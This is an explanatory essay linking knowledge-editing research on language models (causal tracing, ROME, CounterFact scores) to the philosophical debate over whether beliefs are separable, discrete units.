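# What knowledge editing shows about whether language model beliefs are separable units

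## What is a separable belief, and what does it mean to edit one in a language model?

Knowledge editing is a group of techniques for changing a single fact in a language model after training. A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. In the process, it learns many facts. For example, it completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Some of these facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date, as when a footballer changes clubs. Retraining a large model to update one fact makes little sense, so since about 2020 researchers have been looking for ways to replace one fact without changing the rest of the model's knowledge.

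A belief is separable if it can appear, disappear or change while the other beliefs stay the same. Whether anyone can edit a single belief in a language model depends on how the network stores knowledge. Philosophers were debating a closely related question about people decades earlier. On one view, the mind holds beliefs as separate items, which a person can gain or lose one at a time. On the other, each belief is spread across the whole system and mixed with the rest, so nothing in the head corresponds to a single belief.

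### Beliefs as part of a theory that might be false

An eliminativist about something holds that it does not exist. Nearly everyone is an eliminativist about witches. Eliminative materialism, a position in the philosophy of mind, takes this view of mental states such as beliefs. People explain each other's behaviour with an everyday theory of beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology. Eliminativists think this theory is so wrong that its central terms refer to nothing real. Finding mistakes in the theory isn't enough to show this, because people can be badly wrong about things that exist, as ancient astronomers were about the planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* compares two cases. Physicists drastically revised their idea of light but found something to identify it with, electromagnetic radiation. Modern accounts of mental illness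 contain nothing that anyone could sensibly identify with a demon, so demons were rejected as unreal. An eliminativist about beliefs has to show that they will turn out to be like demons, which requires a description of what a belief would have to be like.

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) hold that folk psychology takes beliefs and other propositional attitudes (states of believing, wanting or fearing that something is so) to be "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing further attitudes and, eventually, behaviour. They call this cluster of claims propositional modularity, and it is the description that later writers argue over.

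Discreteness bears most directly on editing. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. The story is odd but makes sense, which they take to show that ordinary talk treats beliefs as things people gain and lose one at a time. They don't claim that Henry's belief could exist by itself, since nobody could hold it without knowing a fair amount about cars, keys and refrigerators. They also don't deny that one belief often leads to others. When Henry hears where the keys are, he may conclude that they aren't in the ignition. But he may not, and people do search the bedroom for keys that they have long believed to be in the kitchen.

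The causal part of the definition requires beliefs to be separate enough for one to have an effect while another does nothing. In another of their examples, Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying. According to folk psychology, there is normally a fact about which one he used, and he may have relied on the hotel belief alone. Beliefs must also have their effects because of what they mean, which is the point of "semantically interpretable". Clouseau's hotel belief bears on the butler's story because it is about the hotel.

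Ramsey and colleagues warn against confusing propositional modularity, which concerns individual beliefs, with the modularity that the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended in 1983. Fodor argued that mental faculties, such as vision and the parsing of speech, each run largely on their own. A mind could have either kind of modularity without the other.

The claim that beliefs come and go one at a time is false if taken strictly. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, retells the story so that Henry forgets he has unplugged the phone. He has then also forgotten that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by telephone, which we ordinarily count as distinct beliefs. Egan treats this as a qualification and grants that folk psychology includes something like propositional modularity. That seems fair, because separability only requires that Henry can lose the belief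 about the phone while keeping his beliefs about the weather.

### Two small networks

Most older models of memory had propositional modularity built in. In the semantic networks that the psychologists Collins and Quillian used around 1970, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Removing a proposition means removing its node and links, which leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

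Connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks, hold information differently. Simple units pass numbers to one another along connections, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The model learns by adjusting these weights and a constant at each unit, called its bias. Ramsey and colleagues built a very small network of this kind to see what happens to individual beliefs in it.

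Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition is encoded as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The training set contained ten truths and six falsehoods about dogs, cats and fish. The network was trained by back-propagation, which shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, until its output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. It also classified some propositions that were not in the training set, such as "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

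Network A has, in a clear sense, stored sixteen propositions, but we can't say where it has stored any one of them. A network of this shape has 68 weights and five biases. Many of these contribute to every answer, and each one affects many propositions. One might ask whether Clouseau used his belief about the train, but asking whether the network used its information about cats in its answer about dogs has no clear meaning.

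Network B was trained the same way as Network A, but with one more true proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, adding this seventeenth proposition would add one node. Ramsey and colleagues describe the differences between Networks A and B as "many and widespread", and no part of those differences represents the proposition about fish eggs.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same things, and Ramsey and colleagues report no second run on the original sixteen propositions. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between A and B comes from the added proposition about fish. A cleaner experiment would be to change one thing a trained network has learned and check what else changed. Nobody did this with Network A, but knowledge editing does roughly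 this with far larger networks.

The two networks support a conditional thesis, that if a certain sort of connectionist model is the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. The model has to encode information in a widely distributed way, and its hidden units must be hard to interpret as symbols. It also has to be a theory of the mind that competes with other psychological theories, since an account of how some other theory is implemented wouldn't count against beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues say it is too early to tell whether human memory is like this, and they expect some readers to reject that kind of connectionism because beliefs obviously exist. Few people would offer a present-day language model as a theory of human memory, so the eliminativist conclusion doesn't transfer to it directly. But the middle of the argument does, because we can still ask whether a network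 that has learned many facts by adjusting shared weights contains anything that corresponds to just one of them.

### The objection about hidden coding

Critics replied that the things a connectionist network has learned may be separate even if casual inspection doesn't show it, and they used an analogy that introduces the idea of editing. A computer running a word processor may scatter the parts of a single sentence over many memory addresses, so a person looking at the raw contents of the memory would struggle to say where any sentence was. Each sentence is still discrete, and someone who knew the system well enough could erase one by altering the right addresses without affecting the others.

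Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that such a hidden coding is impossible, and that their own argument "would be seriously undermined" if one were discovered. But they say critics must show that it is likely, since a bare possibility is no great threat. That was a reasonable position in 1990. Knowledge editing is an attempt to find something of this kind, a way to alter one item in a trained network without changing the others.

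Ramsey and colleagues were less receptive to two other suggestions. The first identifies the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activity across the four hidden units when the network processes that sentence. But the pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking about other things. The second identifies the belief with the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. That disposition does last, but they think that in a distributed network it is "functionally inseparable" from the dispositions behind other patterns, so again no single one could act alone. An experimenter with access to the weights can test this claim to some extent.

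Egan thinks the argument fails even without a hidden coding. The argument starts from the claim that a network has no distinct part for each proposition and concludes that no single proposition can do any causal work in it. That conclusion needs a further premise, that only a distinct part can be a cause, which other sciences don't accept. Molecular geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle cell anaemia, although the chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no special standing in biochemistry. By the same reasoning, a belief could be one thing at the level of psychology even if it is spread across many weights. *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994) offers a network as a concrete counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though that representation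 has no place of its own. The counterexample is open to dispute because the features of the model that are causally discrete may not be the ones that are truly distributed.

If Egan is right, where a fact is stored is a different question from whether it is separable. A fact could be spread over a million weights and still be possible to change on its own, or it could be stored in one compact spot that it shares with a hundred other facts.

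At least one philosopher has used editing results as evidence in this older debate. In 1990 Martin Davies proposed that a network has tacit knowledge of something only if a single inner mechanism is at work in all the cases that share a meaning. For example, a network's answers about where the Eiffel Tower stands should have a common cause, however the question is worded. Davies thought that distributed networks fail this test because the same word produces a different pattern of activity in each context, as "coffee" does in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that modern language models map similar inputs to neighbouring patterns, which may be enough. Budding also cites experiments in which an edit made a model place the Eiffel Tower in another city, even when the prompt was reworded, as one would expect if the answers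 had a common cause. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits fail to carry over to paraphrases, and some change facts they should not affect. Propositional modularity also requires more than a common cause for all the wordings of one fact, because that cause must be distinct from the causes for other facts.

### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which at first encodes little more than the token's identity and its position in the text. The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the state at "Needle" can reflect that "Space" came before it. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP,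 works on one token's state at a time. It multiplies the state by a large table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second table.

Neither component overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its result to what is already there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

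where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP. The hidden state is thus a running sum. Every layer reads the total so far and writes its own addition into it, and a later layer can pick up what an earlier one put there. After the last layer the model converts the state of the final token into a probability for each token that might come next. To produce a longer text it adds the chosen token to the end and goes through the whole process again.

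In the Space Needle example, the word "Seattle" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the information has to come from the weights. These are the numbers in the tables, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt afterwards. GPT-2 XL, which Meng and colleagues used for much of their work, has 1.5 billion weights and is tiny by present standards. Activations, which include hidden states, are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt, and they don't persist after it has processed that prompt. The kangaroo example depends on the same distinction between weights and activations. If a language model has anything like a lasting belief, it has it because of its weights, so most editing methods change weights.

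This design doesn't settle whether facts are separable. All prompts go through the same tables, which sounds like a huge version of Network A. But Meng and colleagues reported evidence that factual associations correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations", mostly in the MLPs of the middle layers. That would be close to the hidden coding that the 1990 critics had in mind, although later experiments have complicated this account considerably.

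### Fact triples and edits

Editing researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Paris, is located in, France). They credit a model with a triple when it gives the right object in response to various prompts that mention the subject and the relation, though nobody has found a list of triples inside a model. The format suits facts about capitals, employers and birthplaces, and would suit Henry's belief about the keys. It is much less suited to Clouseau's suspicion that the butler is lying, or to the belief that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, so the experiments cover a rather narrow range of what people ordinarily call beliefs.

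A tendency to complete sentences correctly may not deserve to be called a belief. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2021) accept that models may not have beliefs in the sense that people do. They use the word anyway, partly because stricter definitions would also exclude many beliefs that real people hold. They expect anything with beliefs to respond to new information and show some logical consistency. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) treats editing as a problem in belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should change its mind, but leaves open whether language models have editable beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which match a model's internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that claims about what a model believes or wants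 need a basis in behaviour.

An edit is an intervention meant to make a model treat a new object as correct for a given subject and relation. It aims to replace $(s, r, o)$ with $(s, r, o^*)$, but it can fail. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish modifying a fact the model already has from injecting one it lacks, such as a transfer that took place after its training. When a relation can have several objects, as with siblings, an injection should add the new sibling without removing the others.

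Suppose someone edits a model so that it places Rome in France instead of Italy. To be consistent with the edit, the model would also have to place the Colosseum in France. Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that a model would need to add, alter or delete to reflect the world after the edit. They write it $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the edit, and call the number of triples in the set the edit's severity. Moving Rome to another country is a much more severe edit than giving the musician Prince an extra sibling.

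The ripple effect of an edit is the set of other facts that ought to change with it, and propagation is the part of that set that the model changes correctly. Suppose an edit moves Rome to France. The edit has propagated to the Colosseum if the model now places the Colosseum in France, but not if the model still places it in Italy or moves it to Spain. Spillover is change in facts that ought to have stayed the same, as when the edited model also places Milan in France. Hase and colleagues had already asked in 2021 whether changing one belief correctly changes the beliefs it entails, and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones.

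The definition leaves some doubt about which facts should change. The Colosseum moves to France only if we assume that it still stands in Rome. One could instead assume that it is still in Italy and conclude that it is no longer in Rome. Cohen and colleagues also include the language spoken in Rome among the facts that should change, which is reasonable if the city has always been French but much less so if it became French last week. *EVEDIT* (2024) uses the term "deduction anchor" for the part of existing knowledge that one assumes to remain true throughout the edit. Two researchers with different anchors can disagree about whether a change in the same edited model is propagation or spillover without either being mistaken. Most people would choose the same anchor for cases like the Colosseum without thinking about it, but such agreement becomes less reliable the further an edit departs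 from anything that could happen.

Some research papers also use "ripple effect" in the opposite sense. *RippleBench* (2025), a benchmark mainly for methods that make a model unlearn a topic, uses the phrase to mean spillover, the unwanted loss of neighbouring knowledge. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes research on both a harmful ripple effect, which reaches irrelevant facts, and a beneficial one, which reaches the facts that follow from the edit. A smaller ripple effect can therefore be a success or a failure, depending on how the paper uses the term.

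## What would an edit show if beliefs were separable, and what if they were not?

Suppose researchers edit a language model so that it places Rome in France, and the edited model still places the Colosseum in Italy. This result alone doesn't establish that the model keeps its facts as separate items, even though one fact changed and a closely related one didn't. Nor does it establish that the model never acquired a belief about Rome and only learned to complete certain sentences with "France". Part of the difficulty is that people who call beliefs "modular" may mean any of four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

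### Four properties

A system stores a belief in one place if some compact part of the system holds it. It stores beliefs separably if one can change while the others stay the same. It uses them selectively if a belief can be active in one inference and inactive in another, as when Inspector Clouseau relies on his belief about the hotel and not on the one about the train. Ramsey and colleagues find selective use in semantic networks too, where a search can end without activating the proposition that cats have paws. A system's beliefs are inferentially integrated if a change in one brings about the changes in others that follow from it.

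A filing cabinet with one card per fact lacks only inferential integration, because changing one card doesn't update the others. A clerk can find the card that lists Rome's country as Italy, replace it with one that lists France, and answer a question about Rome without looking at any other card. The card for the Colosseum will still list Italy until someone changes it too.

Storage in one place is neither necessary nor sufficient for separability. The word processor's sentences are scattered but can still be erased. Now suppose the clerk saves space by noting just once, on a card for the region of Lazio, that everything in the region is in Italy. The information about Rome's country is then on a single card, but that card also covers Tivoli and every other town in Lazio, so nobody can change it for Rome alone.

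A belief is separable if it can change alone, even if changing it usually changes other beliefs too. A spreadsheet is both separable and integrated in this way. When someone types a new number into a cell, every cell with a formula that depends on it also changes. Those cells change through their formulas, and with automatic recalculation switched off, only the first cell would change.

The Lazio card also shows how propagation can occur without inference. If the clerk changes it to "France", the Colosseum moves to France, as it should after the edit to Rome, but so does Tivoli, which should have stayed in Italy. Someone would get the same answer about the Colosseum from the card as from a spreadsheet formula, and would have to ask about Tivoli to tell the two apart. A test of propagation therefore means little without a test of spillover.

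### What each kind of storage predicts

Storage is separable if each fact depends on some part of the system, compact or scattered, that an editor can change without changing other facts. It is holistic if every fact depends on weights that many other facts also depend on, and no part of the system belongs to a single fact. A real network might fall between these extremes. For example, an editor might be able to change a small group of facts without changing others, but not a single fact on its own.

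| What researchers measure | If storage is separable | If storage is holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | High, once a method finds the right part | Often high too, because a large enough change to shared weights can force an answer |
| Spillover | Little, even after many edits | Widespread, and worse as edits accumulate |
| Propagation | No prediction: it depends on whether the system works out consequences | Some related facts change, whether or not they follow from the edit |
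| Value of knowing the location | High, even if the location is a scattered set of weights | Low, because no location belongs to a single fact |

Edit success is the easiest of these to measure but the least useful for distinguishing the two hypotheses. Spillover distinguishes them best, though it needs careful interpretation.

### Overrides and clumsy edits

An edit could change a language model's answer without changing the association that produced the old one. For example, to make the model say that Rome is in France, an edit could add a computation that recognises "Rome" in the prompt and pushes the output towards "France", leaving the old association intact. This override might score very well, with a successful edit and no spillover. It would show that someone can add a single response to a model without disturbing the rest, but not that the original belief was a separate item, because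 the edit never touched it.

A successful edit shows that beliefs are separable only if it replaced the old fact instead of covering it up. One way to check is to reword the question. Another is to ask a related question that the edit didn't specify, for instance by requesting a list of Italian cities and seeing whether Rome is on it. These checks have a limit, because an override that controlled every use of the fact would be hard to distinguish from a new belief, and it isn't clear that the distinction would still matter.

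An edit without spillover can also mislead because the new belief may not have its own part of the model. Network B stores everything that Network A does and one more proposition, yet its weights differ throughout. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that one belief had been added. An editor could get the same effect in a large model by training it on the new fact together with a large sample of old ones. The facts would then be separable in practice, although none would have its own part of the model. Whether that is enough for propositional modularity depends on whether only a distinct part of a system can be a cause, a premise that Egan rejects.

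Spillover is evidence against separability only if the editing method was good enough to avoid it if the beliefs were separable. A clumsy clerk may pull out several cards when he wanted one, even though the cards are separate. The critics' analogy with computer memory also requires the editor to know enough about the system. Spillover from a single method is therefore weak evidence. If many methods produce it, including some designed to prevent it, the evidence against separability is fairly strong, though a better method that nobody has found might still avoid it.

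### Henry's keys

If beliefs are stored separately, editing one may or may not change related beliefs. This is perhaps surprising, because a model looks defective if it has been edited to relocate Rome but still places the Colosseum in its old location. On the everyday conception of belief that Ramsey and colleagues describe, however, Henry can have a long-standing belief that his keys are in the refrigerator and keep searching the bedroom. He has that distinct belief, but it has failed to affect what he does. This would be harder to understand if beliefs were not separate from one another and from his plans. So an edit's failure to propagate to related beliefs does not by itself count against separability.

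There are also reasons to expect such failures in any system with many beliefs. *Framing the web* (Stephens, 2014) cites numerous studies in which people's revision of their beliefs falls far short of coherence, and work in cognitive science on the computational limits of revising everything at once. A set of $n$ beliefs has $2^n$ subsets, so a thinker with a hundred beliefs could not check a new one against every combination of the old ones. A system may therefore store its facts well and still not work out what follows from a change.

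Failed propagation isn't evidence for separability either. After an edit that moves Rome out of Italy, a holistic network might also still place the Colosseum in Italy, because the edit happened to have little effect on that answer.

Henry's case is a limited comparison, though, because he only has a lapse and will look in the refrigerator if someone reminds him. Suppose instead that he always said the keys were in the refrigerator when asked, but never looked there, never sent anyone else there, and was surprised each time he found them there. We would start to doubt that he believed it. A model that places Rome in France when asked what country it is in, but in Italy for every other purpose, is closer to this second Henry. This doubt is about whether the state has the content we attributed to it, not about how the system stores it.

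### Holism about content

Many philosophers who call themselves holists hold that a state counts as the belief that Rome is in France partly because of its relations to other beliefs. This claim about content is independent of holism about storage. If the clerk's card for Rome reads "same country as Milan", anyone can remove it separately, but what we can learn from it about Rome depends on the card for Milan. The dissertation *Quine and Davidson on Meaning and Holism* (1998) distinguishes other doctrines called holism, including holism about confirmation and about interpretation.

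The most famous doctrine is the one about confirmation. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) attacked the assumption that experience can confirm or refute a statement on its own. He compared everything we believe to a fabric, now better known as the web of belief, that touches experience only along its edges. Statements near the edge, such as that there are brick houses on Elm Street, are ones we would readily give up after some particular experience. The laws of logic and the most general parts of physics are nearer the centre and have no special tie to any particular experience. When experience conflicts with the fabric, we have to re-evaluate some statement, and then others logically connected to it, but we have a lot of choice about which. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street can stop believing they are there, or can keep the belief and put the experience down to hallucination.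 We could even revise the logical laws that connect the statements, because those laws are part of the fabric too.

Quine's picture allows single edits to succeed. It describes how reasonable people revise their beliefs, and beliefs that are revised together could still be stored separately. He also thinks we naturally disturb the system as little as possible, so the discovery about Elm Street leads us to reconsider that statement and a few others on the same topic. Facts about capitals and landmarks, the usual targets of editing, are close to the edge in his sense. A model that changed one of them along with a few related facts would be revising much as he expects a person to. An edit to a law of arithmetic would be a harder test of this picture, because so much more depends on it.

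Moving from holism about confirmation to holism about content requires a further step. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, takes it from logical positivism, which identified a sentence's meaning with the way one would verify it. If only whole theories can be verified, then only whole theories have meanings of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes another route, which identifies a word's meaning with the inferences people make with it. It also lists theories, often associated with large language models, on which a word's meaning comes from its distribution across a body of text.

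Donald Davidson compared interpreting a person to measurement. An object has a location only relative to other objects, and he thought that an interpreter could likewise assign a meaning to a sentence only in relation to other sentences. The same is true of beliefs, since we identify each one by its place among many others. On this view, a system with no beliefs about cities or countries could not have a belief about Rome. Ramsey and colleagues accept something similar about Henry's belief.

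The extreme version goes much further. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, defines it as the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of every other. If $Q(t)$ is the set of thoughts that a person has at time $t$, it follows that

$$Q(t) \neq Q(t') \;\Rightarrow\; Q(t) \cap Q(t') = \varnothing$$

On this view, if any thought changes, none of the old thoughts remains. An edit to Rome would then replace every belief in the model, including its beliefs about the weather, however neatly the model stored them, so no experiment could show one belief changing alone, in a model or in Henry. Ludwig argues that this view contradicts itself, and doubts that anyone has seriously held it, including Quine and Davidson. He calls the milder view, that contents come in groups, molecularism.

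Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, argue that the milder view is hard to maintain. If a belief's content consists in some of its inferential connections, they see no principled way to exclude the rest, and if all of them count, two people who disagree about anything share no beliefs. Nobody could change their mind either, because the belief they gave up would have a different content from the one they now reject. Block replies that going from some connections to all of them is a fallacy. No principled number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. I think this reply works against that inference, but molecularists still have to say which connections matter.

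Fodor and Lepore have a second argument, which doesn't depend on the slide. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and the way the phrase combines them. But someone who believes brown cows are dangerous can infer danger from "brown cow" without believing that brown things or cows in general are dangerous. The phrase's inferential role therefore includes something that the roles of its parts don't supply, so meaning and inferential role can't be the same. The encyclopedia reports a reply by Block that also applies here: "dangerous if it is a cow" can be part of the role of "brown", and only someone who already rejects holism would leave it out.

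What failed propagation means depends on which side is right. Fodor thought that content consists in reference, and Block notes that he was even willing to allow "punctate minds" with only one belief. On that view, a model could believe that Rome is in France without drawing any inferences from it. For a molecularist, a state that lacks most of the usual connections probably isn't that belief. The experiment would then have failed to edit a belief, so it wouldn't show whether beliefs can change one at a time. An argument from failed propagation against modularity therefore needs the premises that belief requires this much integration, which is a separate question, and that better edits would fail in the same way.

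Block also describes a graded version, in which contents can be more or less similar, not just the same or different. This fits editing results quite well, since a model may get some consequences of a new fact right and others wrong. But he concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are, so there is no agreed way to turn a propagation score into a degree of belief.

### From separable to modular

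Even a clean edit that replaced the old fact would not test selective use. If we could delete Clouseau's belief about the hotel and he still concluded that the butler was lying, that would not show he had been relying on his belief about the train. An example from Ramsey and colleagues shows why. Alice goes to her office because she wants to talk to her research assistant. She also wants to send some e-mail, and that desire could have taken her there, but it plays no part in her decision this time. If we deleted her desire to talk to the assistant, she might still go to the office to send the e-mail.

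The same could happen with Clouseau. If he still reaches his conclusion when we remove either the hotel belief or the train belief, but not when we remove both, we learn that either one is enough. We don't learn which one he used originally. To find that out, we would need evidence about what happened during the original inference, such as a record of the model's activations, and a way to tell which of them carried the information about the hotel.

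## How do locate-and-edit methods change a single fact?

In locate-and-edit methods, researchers first look for the part of a network that supplies facts, then change only the weights there. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues published together with their evidence for where that part is. Most later methods in the family modify ROME. Researchers usually locate this part once per model rather than for each fact. For example, ROME edits the same layer of GPT-2 XL whether the fact is about a landmark or a footballer.

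### Causal tracing

Causal tracing finds which of a model's activations an answer depends on by corrupting the computation and then restoring it at one point. For example, GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Tracing that answer takes three runs of the model.

In the clean run, the researchers give the model the prompt unchanged and record every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the vectors, so the model loses much of its information about which landmark the prompt mentions, and "Seattle" becomes less likely. In the last run, they add the same noise but restore the hidden state from the clean run at one token and one layer, then let the model continue without further changes. If "Seattle"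 becomes likely again, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on.

The size of the recovery is the state's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Here $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the correct object $o$ in the corrupted run, and the other term is its probability when the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is restored to its clean value. The total effect, $P[o] - P_*[o]$, is how much the noise lowered the probability of $o$.

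Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss. States at the end of the prompt in the last few layers also had large effects, which was expected because the model computes its answer from them, but the effect at the subject was new. When the model processes "Needle", it hasn't yet reached "downtown", so anything it retrieves at that point must be information about the Space Needle in general.

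"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests which component retrieves the fact by restoring the contributions of the MLPs and of attention separately. At the last subject token, MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. In a second test, clean states were restored while the MLPs' output at that token was held at its corrupted values. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it, so the lowest layers' effect must depend on the MLPs in between. Holding the attention output fixed did not produce this pattern.

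The figures for MLPs come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. Restoring the output of just one MLP had almost no effect, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign that the information builds up over several layers. The last token of the subject's name is usually the one that matters, but for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the model relied on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". So the evidence points to activations in a band of middle layers, usually at the end of the subject's name, but it doesn't show which weights put the information there.

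Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output stored information about it, which attention in higher layers later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well, in which case a fact would not have to be stored in a particular layer.

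### Keys and values

ROME treats part of an MLP as a memory. The MLP's first weight matrix and the non-linear function turn the hidden state at "Rome" into a list of numbers called the key, $k$. The second matrix, $W$, multiplies the key to give another list, the value $v$, which the MLP adds to the hidden state. If the proposed mechanism is right, the key identifies the subject and the value contains the model's stored information about it. The idea that one matrix can store many such pairs goes back to work on associative memory in the early 1970s.

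To make the model place Rome in France, an editor needs a key for Rome and a new value to pair with it. The key $k_*$ is easy to get. The editor runs the model on short random texts that end in "Rome" and averages the keys at the last token, so that the result doesn't depend much on the preceding words.

The new value $v_*$ takes a search. The editor leaves all the weights alone and replaces the MLP's output at "Rome" with a trial vector $z$, which gradient descent then adjusts to minimise

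$$-\log P_z[o^* \mid p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

averaged over the random openings. The first term is small when the model completes the prompt $p$, such as "Rome is in the country of", with the new object $o^*$, "France". The second measures how far the model's continuations of $p'$, "Rome is a", have drifted from those of the original model, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. It is there to keep Rome a city.

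The last step changes the weights:

$$W' = W + L\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad L = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator of $L$ is the difference between the value the editor wants for Rome and the value $W$ gives now. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that $W'k_*$ equals $v_*$ exactly. The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$ summarizes the keys already in use, which are the columns of $K$. The full set of keys is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ makes the change smaller in directions that many existing keys share. Of all the changes to $W$ that give Rome exactly its new value, this one causes the smallest total squared error on the old keys, provided the estimate of $C$ is good. An edit to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

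With a little algebra we can work out what the edit does to any other key $k$:

$$W'k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Every other output moves in the same direction as Rome's, by a fraction that depends on how much its key overlaps with Rome's key.

### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, so the memory returns each key unchanged. Let Rome's key be $k_* = (1, 0)$ and let the new value be $v_* = (0, 1)$. The current output for Rome is $(1, 0)$, so the gap is $(-1, 1)$. The denominator is 1, and therefore

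$$L = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rome's key now gives $(0, 1)$, as intended. A subject with the key $(0, 1)$, at right angles to Rome's, gives $(0, 1)$ both before and after the edit. But suppose Milan's key is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its output moves from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$, a shift of $(-0.6, 0.6)$, which is 60% of the change meant for Rome. Whether the model would now also place Milan in France depends on how the later layers process the shifted value.

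In this picture, the more keys overlap, the less separable the facts are. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) derives that the overlap determines how much edits interfere with other knowledge, and reports overlap in every language model tested. It also finds that the overlap follows a regular trend with model size, and suggests trying edits on larger and sparser models.

The keys for two facts about the same subject overlap completely, because attention only looks backwards. In a prompt like "Rome is in the country of", the model forms the key at "Rome", before it has read which relation the prompt is about. The same key therefore has to serve for Rome's country, its river and its mayor. ROME replaces everything stored under that key, and checks that the other facts are still right only with the prompt "Rome is a". The edit sometimes damages those other facts. After an edit that made Microsoft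 the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### CounterFact and the standard scores

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, the dataset on which most editing papers still report results. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false replacement. In one record, the headquarters of Gazi University is changed from Ankara to Glasgow. The team chose false facts because earlier tests often used edits to which the model already assigned a high probability, which made editing look easier than it is.

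Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same measure on two rewordings of the prompt. Specificity, also called the neighbourhood score, uses ten prompts about other subjects for which the old object is correct. After an edit from Ankara to Glasgow, for example, the model should still prefer Ankara as the headquarters of the Turkish Red Crescent. The older zsRE dataset tests specificity with a randomly chosen fact instead, and Meng and colleagues found that this test barely detects damage, because spillover is most likely among close neighbours.

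| Model and edits | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, single edits | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
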